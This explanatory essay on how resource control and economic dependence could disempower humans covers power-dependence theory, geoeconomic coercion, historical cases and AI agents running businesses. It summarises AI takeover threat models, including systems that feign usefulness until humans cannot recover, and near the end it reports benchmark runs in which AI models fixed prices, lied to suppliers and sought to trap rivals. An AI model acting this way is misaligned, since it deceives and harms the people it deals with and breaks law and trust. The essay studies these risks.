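# How control of resources and economic dependence could disempower humans

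## What it means to lose power through resources

People lose power through resources when control over their own lives, or over the direction of their society, passes to whoever holds the things they need. Landlords, colonial companies and oil states have all held this kind of power. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems, or the companies and states that run them, could gain it on a much larger scale by owning and supplying what people live on.

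Suppose a village of two hundred households has one good well. An outsider buys the well from the village council at a fair price, fences it and charges a small fee per bucket. A year later, the outsider asks each household to send someone to work on the outsider's land at harvest, and gives no water to those that refuse. Most households send someone. The outsider now has power over the village, in the sense of being able to get others to do what they would otherwise not do. The philosopher Adam Bales takes this sense of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024).

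The outsider's power depends on where else the villagers can find water. Dependence is how much one party needs something another controls, given how hard it is to get elsewhere. If a clean stream runs ten minutes away, the villagers barely depend on the well. The stream is their outside option, which is what they can still have if they refuse the deal. If the stream were three hours away, the outsider could demand nearly anything that a household minds less than a six-hour round trip.

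Suppose the outsider spends the fees on a pump and irrigates the fields. Harvests double, and every household eats better than it did before the sale. But the outsider keeps most of the gain and decides whose fields get water, which leaves the council little to decide. In relative disempowerment like this, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Suppose instead that a bottling company offers more for the water than the whole village can pay, and the outsider accepts. The villagers can no longer meet even their basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment. This can happen without the outsider needing their labor, giving them orders or wanting to rule them.

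Either loss may be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. A village can still leave a bad bargain over its well if it can dig a second one or elect a council that buys back the first.

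### Three routes to domination

A would-be ruler can gain power over people by outthinking them (through persuasion, deception or better strategy), by using force, or by controlling what they need. Most stories about AI catastrophe rely on the first two. A system becomes much cleverer than its makers, deceives them and then suddenly seizes power.

In practice, the routes to losing power overlap. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed the ways a rational system might take what others own as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Of these, only trade involves neither trickery nor violence, and even trade favors the cleverer party. Property rights also depend on force. The fence around the well keeps the villagers out because the police would come if they tore it down.

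The main thing control of resources adds by itself is that it works even on people who understand what is happening. Every villager may be cleverer than the owner of the well, and together they outnumber the owner, but neither advantage gets them any water. The owner also needs no private army, because the state protects this purchase as it protects any other. Each step on the way can be a sale that both sides were glad to make, so there may be no moment at which anyone has an obvious reason to resist. But the owner's reliance on the state is also a weakness, because the state can cap the fee or take the well back for as long as the villagers have a say in government.

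### Who could do the dominating

The dominator could be an AI system with aims that nobody intended to give it, a company that uses AI to run its business, or a state that uses AI to raise revenue and keep order.

Most of these mechanisms don't depend on who owns the AI systems or on whether the systems seek power, just as one species can starve out another without planning to. Wages can fall because machines do the same work for less, and land or energy can become too expensive for people because automated industry bids more for it. An owner who reinvests faster than everyone else, which could be a pension fund, eventually holds most of the wealth. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry has less need of its people, even if every machine is obedient. A society can come to rely on a system too heavily to switch it off, even if the system does nothing to keep itself on.

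An AI's own aims matter when it gathers money and property for itself rather than for its owner, and they also affect who ends up in charge. If AI systems only ever serve their owners, some people remain very powerful and the rest of humanity loses its power to them. Humanity as a whole loses power only if the owners also lose control, either because AI systems take it or because competition leaves the owners with no real choices.

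### Where the idea came from

The AI version of the argument began with a single machine acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In a March 2008 talk that survives as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. Omohundro later added that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and so would have a reason to rob banks.

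The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means serve nearly every end, so we can predict that an intelligent agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to drivers who are headed to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Popular versions of the thesis tend to omit Bostrom's conditions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources, or that faces rivals as strong as itself.

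J. Dmitri Gallow raised a more basic challenge in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but found no better than even odds that it would choose to gather resources. Critics reply that no action in Gallow's models closely resembles gathering resources, which an agent does to be better placed later. It is unclear who is right, but the dispute matters less than it might seem, because companies' goals aren't picked at random. Investors set companies up to accumulate resources, and an AI system that runs a company's affairs takes over that task.

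*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes humans losing control across a whole economy rather than to a single machine. In Christiano's account, machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing someone's wealth on paper, and worse at goals such as increasing their effective control over resources. Investors own shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano called this going out with a whimper. In a second scenario, which he called going out with a bang, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems make themselves useful while that helps them gain influence,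 then stop behaving as intended once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

One commenter on the post objected that such tellings mislead readers into thinking no robot armies are involved, when the AI systems end up controlling military power and using it to expropriate humanity. That seems right about the second story. In the first, no army takes part, and the investors lose control while they still hold legal title, largely because they are outthought and manipulated. In a later interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to a hundred billion AI "employees", they have no other options, and the system could also stop them from undoing the change. The lack of other options is dependence, and the power to stop people will in the end include force.

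In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine agent causing it. Critch attributes these outcomes to robust agent-agnostic processes, which carry on in much the same way whichever agents perform their parts, as wars and economies do. In one story, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. The story depends on competition weakening the companies' obedience to their shareholders, for instance because companies that stop to consult their owners lose business to companies that do not. Otherwise, one could object that a company that obeys its shareholders would never spend its resources against their interests, however automated it was.

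### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put these strands together in January 2025. They argue that AI which improves step by step, with no coordinated bid for power by anyone, could still end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They build the case from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
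2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary, since none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively.
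5. Trouble spreads from one system to the next. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which brings them further profit.
6. If the drift goes far enough in all the systems together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case they can no longer keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A well owner who needs the villagers to bring in the harvest has to keep them alive and more or less willing to work, whatever the owner thinks of them, but an owner who sells the water to a bottling company does not. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this protection because no society has ever been without it. The most common objection is that new technology has usually made people better off, and they reply that it did so while growth still needed people. This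 is plausible but hard to test, because no economy has yet managed without human labour. The evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different premise, arguing that gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, take for granted that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. The scenarios do depend on something close to that assumption. If progress stopped while many important jobs still required people, the third claim would prove only partly true, and workers and voters would keep much of their leverage.

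The same six researchers presented the argument in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026 it had reached a general news audience through Shaun Raviv's CBS News article, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Whether AI's gain must be people's loss

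Bales grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether people must then lose theirs. Power over someone implies that another person loses power, but people can gain power to do things without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and also leaves other people more capable. Bales shows that the quick argument that one party's gain in power is always another's loss confuses these two meanings. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that AI systems will gather power to do things, so a further argument is needed to show that humans would be disempowered.

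Loss of power also takes several forms. Bales describes domination, where someone holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. The village has experienced all three, in the forced harvest work, the sale of its drinking water and the idle council.

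Bales finds that the argument that AI would dominate humans requires AI systems strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to have some use for human labour or some fear of human resistance, since otherwise they would gain nothing by ruling. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. The argument is also strongest if AI systems would gain more from force than from trade, which may not be true. Force invites people to retaliate with whatever AI systems they still control, while a trading partner has a reason to keep the peace. Bales concedes that trade can be a means of control, and mentions critics who say this of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank and of China's Belt and Road lending. But Bales notes that anyone who argues that AI could control people through trade has to explain why and how economic ties with AI would disempower them.

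Incapacitation does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI system can take the resources people live on without needing or fearing them. The effect on people depends on how much the system takes and whether the supply can grow. A new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, but theft or a rush on a limited stock leaves others with less. A system with modest goals would need modest resources and leave plenty behind. Only goals with no natural limit, stretching over long periods and large scales, would push a system to take nearly everything. In a milder case, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy and people have no say in what happens elsewhere.

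Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, with systems far more capable than people pursuing power without limit. Bales thinks the existing arguments for expecting this are speculative and the question is unsettled.

Bales's conclusion is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He sets aside cases where a group of people uses AI to dominate everyone else, or where the world becomes too complex for people to steer. A footnote allows that many systems, each seeking only modest resources, could together leave people without enough. Kulveit and colleagues in effect describe this last possibility. Their scenario still requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role, but none of those machines has to seek all the resources. Bales's result therefore counts heavily against confident claims that a single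 AI will take everything, but much less against the claim that ordinary buyers and sellers could price people out of an economy that no longer needs their work.

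## Why needing a supplier gives the supplier power

Bales asks anyone who thinks AI could control people through trade to explain how economic ties would do it. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson gave an answer that applies to any two parties. He argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than a person, so "X has power" is an empty statement until we add over whom. Researchers at the time tended to treat power as a personal trait and would rank a town's residents from most to least powerful, but someone who dominates one neighbor may give way to another.

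### Power as the other side of dependence

In this theory, A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. It equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

As with the well and the stream, B's dependence rises with B's need and falls the more easily B can get what it needs elsewhere. Emerson did not say exactly how need and alternatives combine, and thought only evidence could settle that.

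A usually needs something from B too, which gives B power over A. The owner of the village well has power over the households, but if the owner's crops will rot without their help at harvest, they also have power over the owner. The side that depends less has the advantage. If they depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. For example, if two companies would each go bankrupt without the other, each has a great deal of control over what the other does.

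Power in this sense is a potential, and we can observe it only when A demands something B would rather not do. A supplier that has never threatened anyone may have as much power as one that makes threats every week. The demand doesn't have to concern the thing B needs. The owner of the well used water to get farm work, and someone who craves another person's love and respect may follow that person into crime.

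Power can also be hard to see because people adapt to it. Someone who keeps facing a painful demand may come to value different things, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and suggested that it might explain why members of low castes sometimes lose their freedom without apparent pain. But cost reduction leaves people as dependent as before. The balance returns only if the dependence changes, for instance because the weaker side finds another source of what it needs.

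One problem with the equation is that it is nearly true by definition. Emerson thought dependence covered most if not all forms of power. If so, a person held at gunpoint "depends" on the gunman to stay alive, and it is hard to imagine any observation that would prove the theory wrong. To make predictions with it, we have to measure need and alternatives separately from who gets their way, as economists do with bargaining models.

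### What losing an alternative costs

Suppose a farmer in the village can grow crops worth $100 a season with water from the well, which costs nothing to pump. Without the well, the farmer can haul water from a stream and clear $60. If the farmer does that, the well's owner can sell the same water to someone else for $20. A deal between them creates a surplus of $20 over the $80 they would make separately. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, each side gets what it could have had alone plus half the surplus, so the farmer ends up with $70 and the owner with $30.

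Now suppose the stream dries up, so the farmer can make only $10 without the well. Then a bottling company starts bidding for the water.

| Situation | Farmer's outside option | Owner's outside option | Surplus from a deal | Farmer gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream flows | $60 | $20 | $20 | $70 | $30 |
| The stream dries up | $10 | $20 | $70 | $45 | $55 |
| The company bids $80 | $10 | $80 | $10 | $15 | $85 |
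| The company bids $95 | $10 | $95 | No deal | $10 | $95 |

When the stream dries up, the farmer loses $25 a season, even though the farmer wasn't using the stream and the well yields as much as before. Every $1 drop in the value of the farmer's outside option costs the farmer 50 cents. The surplus from the deal also grows from $20 to $70, so the farmer has more reason to sign than before. Large gains from trade therefore don't show that the weaker party is safe, since they may be large only because that party has no good alternative. In the last row, the company outbids the farmer, which is absolute disempowerment if a household can't live on $10.

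*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis between two countries in which the one under more pressure concedes half the difference between their losses. If a cutoff causes a loss of 50 for the buyer and 10 for the supplier, the buyer gives up 20. If their losses are equal, neither gives up anything. Losses mean political pressure on each government, which depends on how much the public will tolerate. In the model, supplies can fall by some amount before the defending government feels any pressure, and that amount is larger where the public and institutions back leaders who hold out. A country can therefore become less dependent without finding a new supplier if its people are willing to go short for a while.

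### How much a controller can demand

An even split assumes that the two sides haggle as equals. A supplier with many small customers can instead name its terms and let each customer take them or leave them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, use offers of this kind to explain how powerful countries get foreign firms and governments to do things against their own interests. The controller's demands have a ceiling, which economists call the participation constraint. A target gives in only if that leaves it at least as well off as refusing and losing the supply:

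V − T ≥ V°

V is what the target's position is worth with the supply, T is what the target loses by meeting all the controller's demands, and V° is what the target has left if it refuses. T can therefore be at most V − V°. For the farmer, that limit is $40 while the stream flows and $90 once it has dried up. If the owner demands the full $90, the farmer is left with $10, which is no better than having no well. The owner can take the $90 in money, in work, or in the form of a vote on the village council.

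Whoever controls a supply can demand more by making the supply more valuable or by making refusal more painful. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines both methods in a model of international payment services, which become more useful as more people use them. The dominant country in the model promotes its own system by the same rule that a benevolent world planner would follow, because customers who benefit more have more to lose. But it also discourages foreign firms from using their home systems, which then stay small and make poor substitutes. A supplier can therefore gain power over customers while serving them well at a low price. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same economists expect such effects to matter more as economies rely more on goods and services with large economies of scale, including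 information technology and AI.

A threat is also stronger if it covers several things. China's Belt and Road programme offers developing countries loans, infrastructure and access to manufactured goods as a package, so a government that defaults on a loan risks losing all of them.

Dealing with people one at a time also helps the controller. A firm deciding whether to comply with a country's demand considers only its own costs, which may be far smaller than what the concession is worth to that country. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton et al., 2026) finds that a dominant country gains power from this difference, and loses some of that advantage when it pressures the firm's government instead. In the village, any one household might trade its vote for water, since one vote rarely decides anything. But an owner who makes two hundred such trades controls the council, and the households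 would never have given up that control for the same water if they had decided together.

This assumes that the target believes the threat. In these models, the dominant country loses nothing by cutting off one small firm, so its threat is believable. But an owner who cut off the whole village would lose every fee and every harvest worker. The ceiling is the most a controller could get from a credible threat, and a controller that needs its customers will often have to accept less.

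### Why the last few percent matter most

A choke point is an input that one party largely controls and that users cannot easily replace. The damage a cutoff would do depends on the controller's share of the supply, but it isn't proportional to that share. In the model that trade economists use most, a buyer spreads its spending over several suppliers whose versions of a good are similar without being identical. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one version replaces another, and a higher number means it is easier. If suppliers that received a share w of the spending cut the buyer off, the cost of the good is multiplied by

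(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

for any s above 1. This follows from how the model defines the cost of a mixed basket. Each supplier adds one term to a sum, in proportion to its share of spending, and the cost of the basket is that sum raised to the power −1/(s − 1). Take away suppliers with 95% of the spending and only a twentieth of the sum is left. When s is 3, the cost goes up by the square root of 20, or about 4.5 times.

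Clayton and colleagues use the same formula, with w as the controller's share of what a country buys abroad. They use elasticities from earlier studies, 6 for goods and most services and about 1.78 for finance, where people find it hard to switch suppliers. The table shows how many times more the foreign basket costs after a cutoff.

| Share cut off | s = 6 (most goods) | s = 3 | s = 1.78 (finance) |
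|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |

In the middle column, the cost rises more as the share goes from 85% to 95% than as it goes from 50% to 85%. As the share approaches 100%, the cost grows without limit.

By the same arithmetic, a small rival can greatly reduce a dominant supplier's power. If s is 3 and the rival grows from 1% of the market to 10%, losing the dominant supplier would raise costs about threefold instead of tenfold. Another ten points would reduce the increase only to a factor of 2.2. A rival with 10% of the market has little power itself, since its withdrawal would raise costs by only about 5%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. They therefore think American policymakers are wrong to take comfort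 in China's small share of world finance. The United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries use, and in that range losing a few points of market share reduces their power most.

The figures in the table overstate the harm to a whole economy, because firms can switch to domestic suppliers and may spend little on the input. In the average country in 2019, about 5% of spending went to financial services. Foreign providers supplied 17% of those services, and the American-led group accounted for 78% of the foreign part. Losing that group would make foreign finance about seven times as expensive, but with these averages the model implies that firms would lose only about 7% of their profits. Dependence varies widely between countries. By the same method, Mexican firms would lose about 13% of their profits if they lost everything they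 buy from the United States, while Chinese firms would lose less than 1%.

Other assumptions make the model too reassuring. It assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases, so it is of little use for predicting the first weeks of a cutoff, when a hospital or a power station may be unable to keep running. It also assumes that only one small country is cut off, and that this country can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the old price. If every customer lost the main supplier on the same day, a rival with a tenth of the market couldn't serve them all. A small rival therefore protects a single country much better than it would protect a whole world that depends on one source.

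A country that builds its own backup system also gives up some of the benefits of sharing one with everyone else. In the simplest version of the model, the controller of the shared system would take all the gains from it anyway, so every country bans that system and relies on its own. They all end up poorer than they would be if no one could make threats.

### Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe

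The best-known historical example is Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors in the 1930s, which the economist Albert Hirschman made the main case in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman pointed out that even when both sides gained from trade, one could gain much more and would therefore have much more to lose if the trade stopped. Many economists had assumed that trade was politically harmless because both sides entered it freely and both gained. Hirschman also devised an index of concentration to measure how far a country relied on a few trading partners.

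Alacevich (2024) explains in *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe* that Hirschman thought a country seeking power would offer its partners unusually good terms at first, then change them once the partners could no longer easily get out. Jacob Viner, another economist, had described something similar in 1940. Most of the Balkan countries were satisfied with their German trade deals for the first two or three years. Germany then bought more and more of their exports, and could bargain harder as they came to depend on it. Germany's power here came from buying, since an exporter with only one customer is as exposed as a customer with only one supplier.

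The historian Albrecht Ritschl later checked how much Germany had gained from this. Germany had stopped publishing many statistics relevant to rearmament in the mid-1930s (Ritschl 1991, *Die deutsche Zahlungsbilanz 1936-1941 und das Problem des Devisenmangels vor Kriegsbeginn*), but its secret records of foreign currency balances for 1938 to 1940 survived in the archives. Ritschl (2001) used these records in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. In general, Germany began to exploit other countries when its army occupied them, and then did so on a massive scale.

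Ritschl also found that German strategy was only part of the reason south-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany. The region's trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and after adjustments the pattern of trade looked much like that of 1913, before the First World War. The loss of Soviet trade fits the theory well, because Germany's partners became more dependent on it when they lost an alternative, whether or not Germany contributed to the loss.

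These findings count against the idea that a dominant trading partner can strip others of their wealth without using force. They count less against Hirschman's claim about political influence, because currency balances record money and goods and wouldn't show that a government had changed its foreign policy to keep a customer. Successful threats are also hard to observe, since nobody has to carry them out. Still, if Germany had had strong power over its neighbors before the war, it would probably have taken more from them, because it badly needed foreign currency and raw materials.

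Germany's default on its foreign debts in the 1930s supports the theory more clearly. Germany relied on some creditor countries more than others for foreign currency and raw materials. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) find that this gave the creditors unequal leverage, which allowed Germany to settle with them separately and default selectively.

Economic pressure has also forced a major power to back down. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack. According to Clayton and colleagues, the risk of a currency crisis led Britain to agree to withdraw its troops from the canal. Economic pressure may have achieved so much more in this case partly because Britain needed help quickly, while the Balkan countries could adjust their trade over several years.

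### Russia's payment system after 2014

Russia tried to reduce its dependence on foreign card networks before anyone fully exploited it. Sanctions imposed after it seized Crimea in 2014 left hundreds of thousands of people with Visa and Mastercard cards that no longer worked, according to The Financial Revolutionist's *Visa and Mastercard still work in Russia. How?*. That year the central bank founded a national company to process card payments. Under laws passed in 2015, Visa and Mastercard had to send all their transactions inside Russia through it. The company also launched its own card, Mir, and the state guaranteed it a market. The Bank of Russia's *National Payment System* (2026) lists pensioners, civil servants, other public employees and people on welfare among those who receive one.

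Even so, Mir grew fairly slowly. A payments consultant told Fortune (2022) that Visa and Mastercard had split the market about evenly in 2015 and shared it three ways with Mir by 2020. Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026) cites a central bank figure of 25.7% for Mir's share of card transactions in late 2021. So Visa and Mastercard still dominated the market when they left Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

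Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks kept working in Russian shops because the national company was already processing the payments. Russia's most important protection was therefore the processing rule, which covered every domestic card payment, rather than the popularity of its own card. In May 2026, Visa and Mastercard still had a little under 17% of the market, and the central bank was trying to get rid of the remaining cards.

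The protection mostly did not extend abroad. Russians often could not use their cards in other countries, and only a handful of countries, most of them former Soviet states, accepted Mir, as PYMNTS reported in *Russia's Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure*. Sanctioned banks also lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. CGAP's *National Payment Systems in ECA Show Resilience in Crisis Times* reports that people with accounts at these banks could no longer send money abroad in most currencies. Russia had also built its own messaging system, which the Bank of Russia says reduced the impact, though the bank is not a neutral judge of its own project.

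Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American-led group's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% before 2014 to about 84%. Russia also used less foreign finance overall, and the two changes together roughly halved the group's financial power over Russia. Given their elasticity for finance, a cutoff would make foreign finance about thirty times as expensive if the group's share were 93%, and about ten times if it were 84%. But the data have gaps, and different ways of filling them give different results. One series shows only a slight decline, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. China and India also helped Russia withstand sanctions by continuing to buy its oil and gas.

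What happened to Russia's payment cards is better documented, and it shows that a large state can protect its domestic payments if it has several years to prepare and can force foreign companies to use its system. Russia also had a warning in 2014, from a cutoff small enough to survive. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can keep more of its power by binding itself to use it sparingly, because others then see less need to build alternatives. Customers of a supplier that has never cut anyone off have little reason to pay for a second system they may never use.

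## How AI systems can come to hold money and property

An AI system can control property without owning any. Suppose the owner of a village well gets tired of running it and hands the work to an AI system, one task at a time.

### From a small budget to a whole business

The owner starts by giving the system a little money for pump parts. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company similarly gave an AI agent a checking account with $250 and a virtual card with another $100. The money still belongs to the owner, and the agent only decides how to spend it. The owner can take back control by canceling the card, and loses roughly what the agent has already spent.

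Next, the owner lets the system sign contracts. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, did something close to this with a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the company signed the lease, then gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. As the tenant, the company owes the rent even if the agent runs the café badly. An owner can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, but usually remains bound by contracts the agent has already made.

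Then the system takes over the whole business. It sets the fee per bucket, hires mechanics and keeps the accounts. The owner still owns the well and can dismiss the system, but somebody else must then run the well. The system may hold the only record of the suppliers, the passwords and the state of the pump. To take the business back, the owner needs fallback capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and suppliers that let people manage without a system they rely on.

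The owner may also transfer the well to a company they own and put the AI system in charge of the company. The owner can still replace the system or dissolve the company, and a court can seize its assets. But if the shares pass to a thousand small investors, perhaps none of them will have both the votes and the interest to step in.

Finally, the owner stops withdrawing the profits. The system goes on deciding how to invest money that the owner could claim, though it gains no new rights. Leaving the money in may be sensible if the system earns more with it than the owner could. After twenty years, the company may have bought the stream and most of the fields. The owner is entitled to all of it, but would have to ask the system how much the company can safely pay out. Christiano's investors are in much the same position, because they legally own wealth they don't control.

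None of these steps requires an AI system to break the law, though it could also acquire assets by theft or fraud. A human owns everything throughout, directly or through shares, but acting on that ownership becomes harder and more expensive.

### What current law allows

The law does not give AI systems rights, so they cannot own property in their own names, but they can run companies that do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reviews the American rules. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but the directors can approve whatever an AI system recommends. Limited liability companies face looser rules. Delaware and Wyoming let people form one without naming its owners, and the federal government currently exempts companies created in the United States from reporting their owners.

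Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, which make decisions through software rules rather than a conventional board. The legal scholars Lynn LoPucki and Shawn Bayern have argued that software can already control a legal entity. If they are right, someone in parts of the United States could put a village's well under an AI system's control today, and the villagers might be unable to find out who owned it.

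### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would name its owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it appeared in the register.

An A-corp acts through digital keys. The owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law permits the company to do, including spend all its money. The manager can also issue limited tokens to other AI systems. One token might let a system view some settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. A bank would check that a payment request carried a valid token, and investigators could later trace the token to the company and its owner.

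A-corps are meant to provide accountability. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a court may be unable to tell which of them caused some harm. An A-corp gives the court a stable entity to hold liable, with assets it can confiscate. It should also deter misconduct, since a system that manages an A-corp would lose money and computing power it needs for its goals if the company had to pay damages. This deterrent requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, not that they have feelings.

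An obvious objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate resources at people's expense, a concern for which the proposal cites Kulveit and colleagues. Its response is that the returns from automation will go to someone, and without A-corps they may well go to the few companies that own the technology. A government can tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters can also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they have a record of trustworthy behavior.

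This is a fair reply to the claim that A-corps would create the problem. But taxes and size limits protect people only while governments still answer to voters, so it is a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that voters lose influence as the economy stops depending on them. A register of owners would help in either case, because a government can't tax or break up holdings it can't find.

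The proposal also has an internal tension. As a footnote concedes, an owner whose goals differ from the system's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. A manager that expects this has little to lose from a fine. The footnote suggests that owners might instead pay their AI systems "salaries", in the form of permission to use some of the assets for the systems' own goals. The deterrent therefore works best when people leave wealth under AI control, which is what the objection warns about. (Goldstein and Salib have separately proposed property rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace with them.)

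### Price-fixing in simulated shops

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) has AI models run a simulated vending machine business, partly to test whether they can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot its orders.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers cheat and others go out of business. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. A simulated year cost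 $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 played it in July 2026 under human pseudonyms. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, recounts how Sol got the others to agree to a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened.

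Sol won that round with about $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi, according to TechFeed. Opus learned to play the same way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all its runs and returned to coordinating prices after noting that this could violate American antitrust law.

Some models also exploited rivals that needed something from them. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate ones at a considerable markup. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

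None of this seems to be an unavoidable result of pursuing profit. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one email it claimed that a previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than the prices it had really paid. But Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, and Astra earned the most. The evidence is mixed, though, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier Claude models and also performed worse.

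### Shops with real customers

AI systems have done much worse with real customers. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model could search the web, take notes and talk to customers through the office chat system, and was told to make a profit. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because of discounts. Andon Labs ran other vending machines that year, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent let a customer buy credit at happy-hour prices to spend later, so it was in effect borrowing from the customer on terrible terms.

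Newer models have not yet solved this. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300 and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and most of them were idle for more than half the time.

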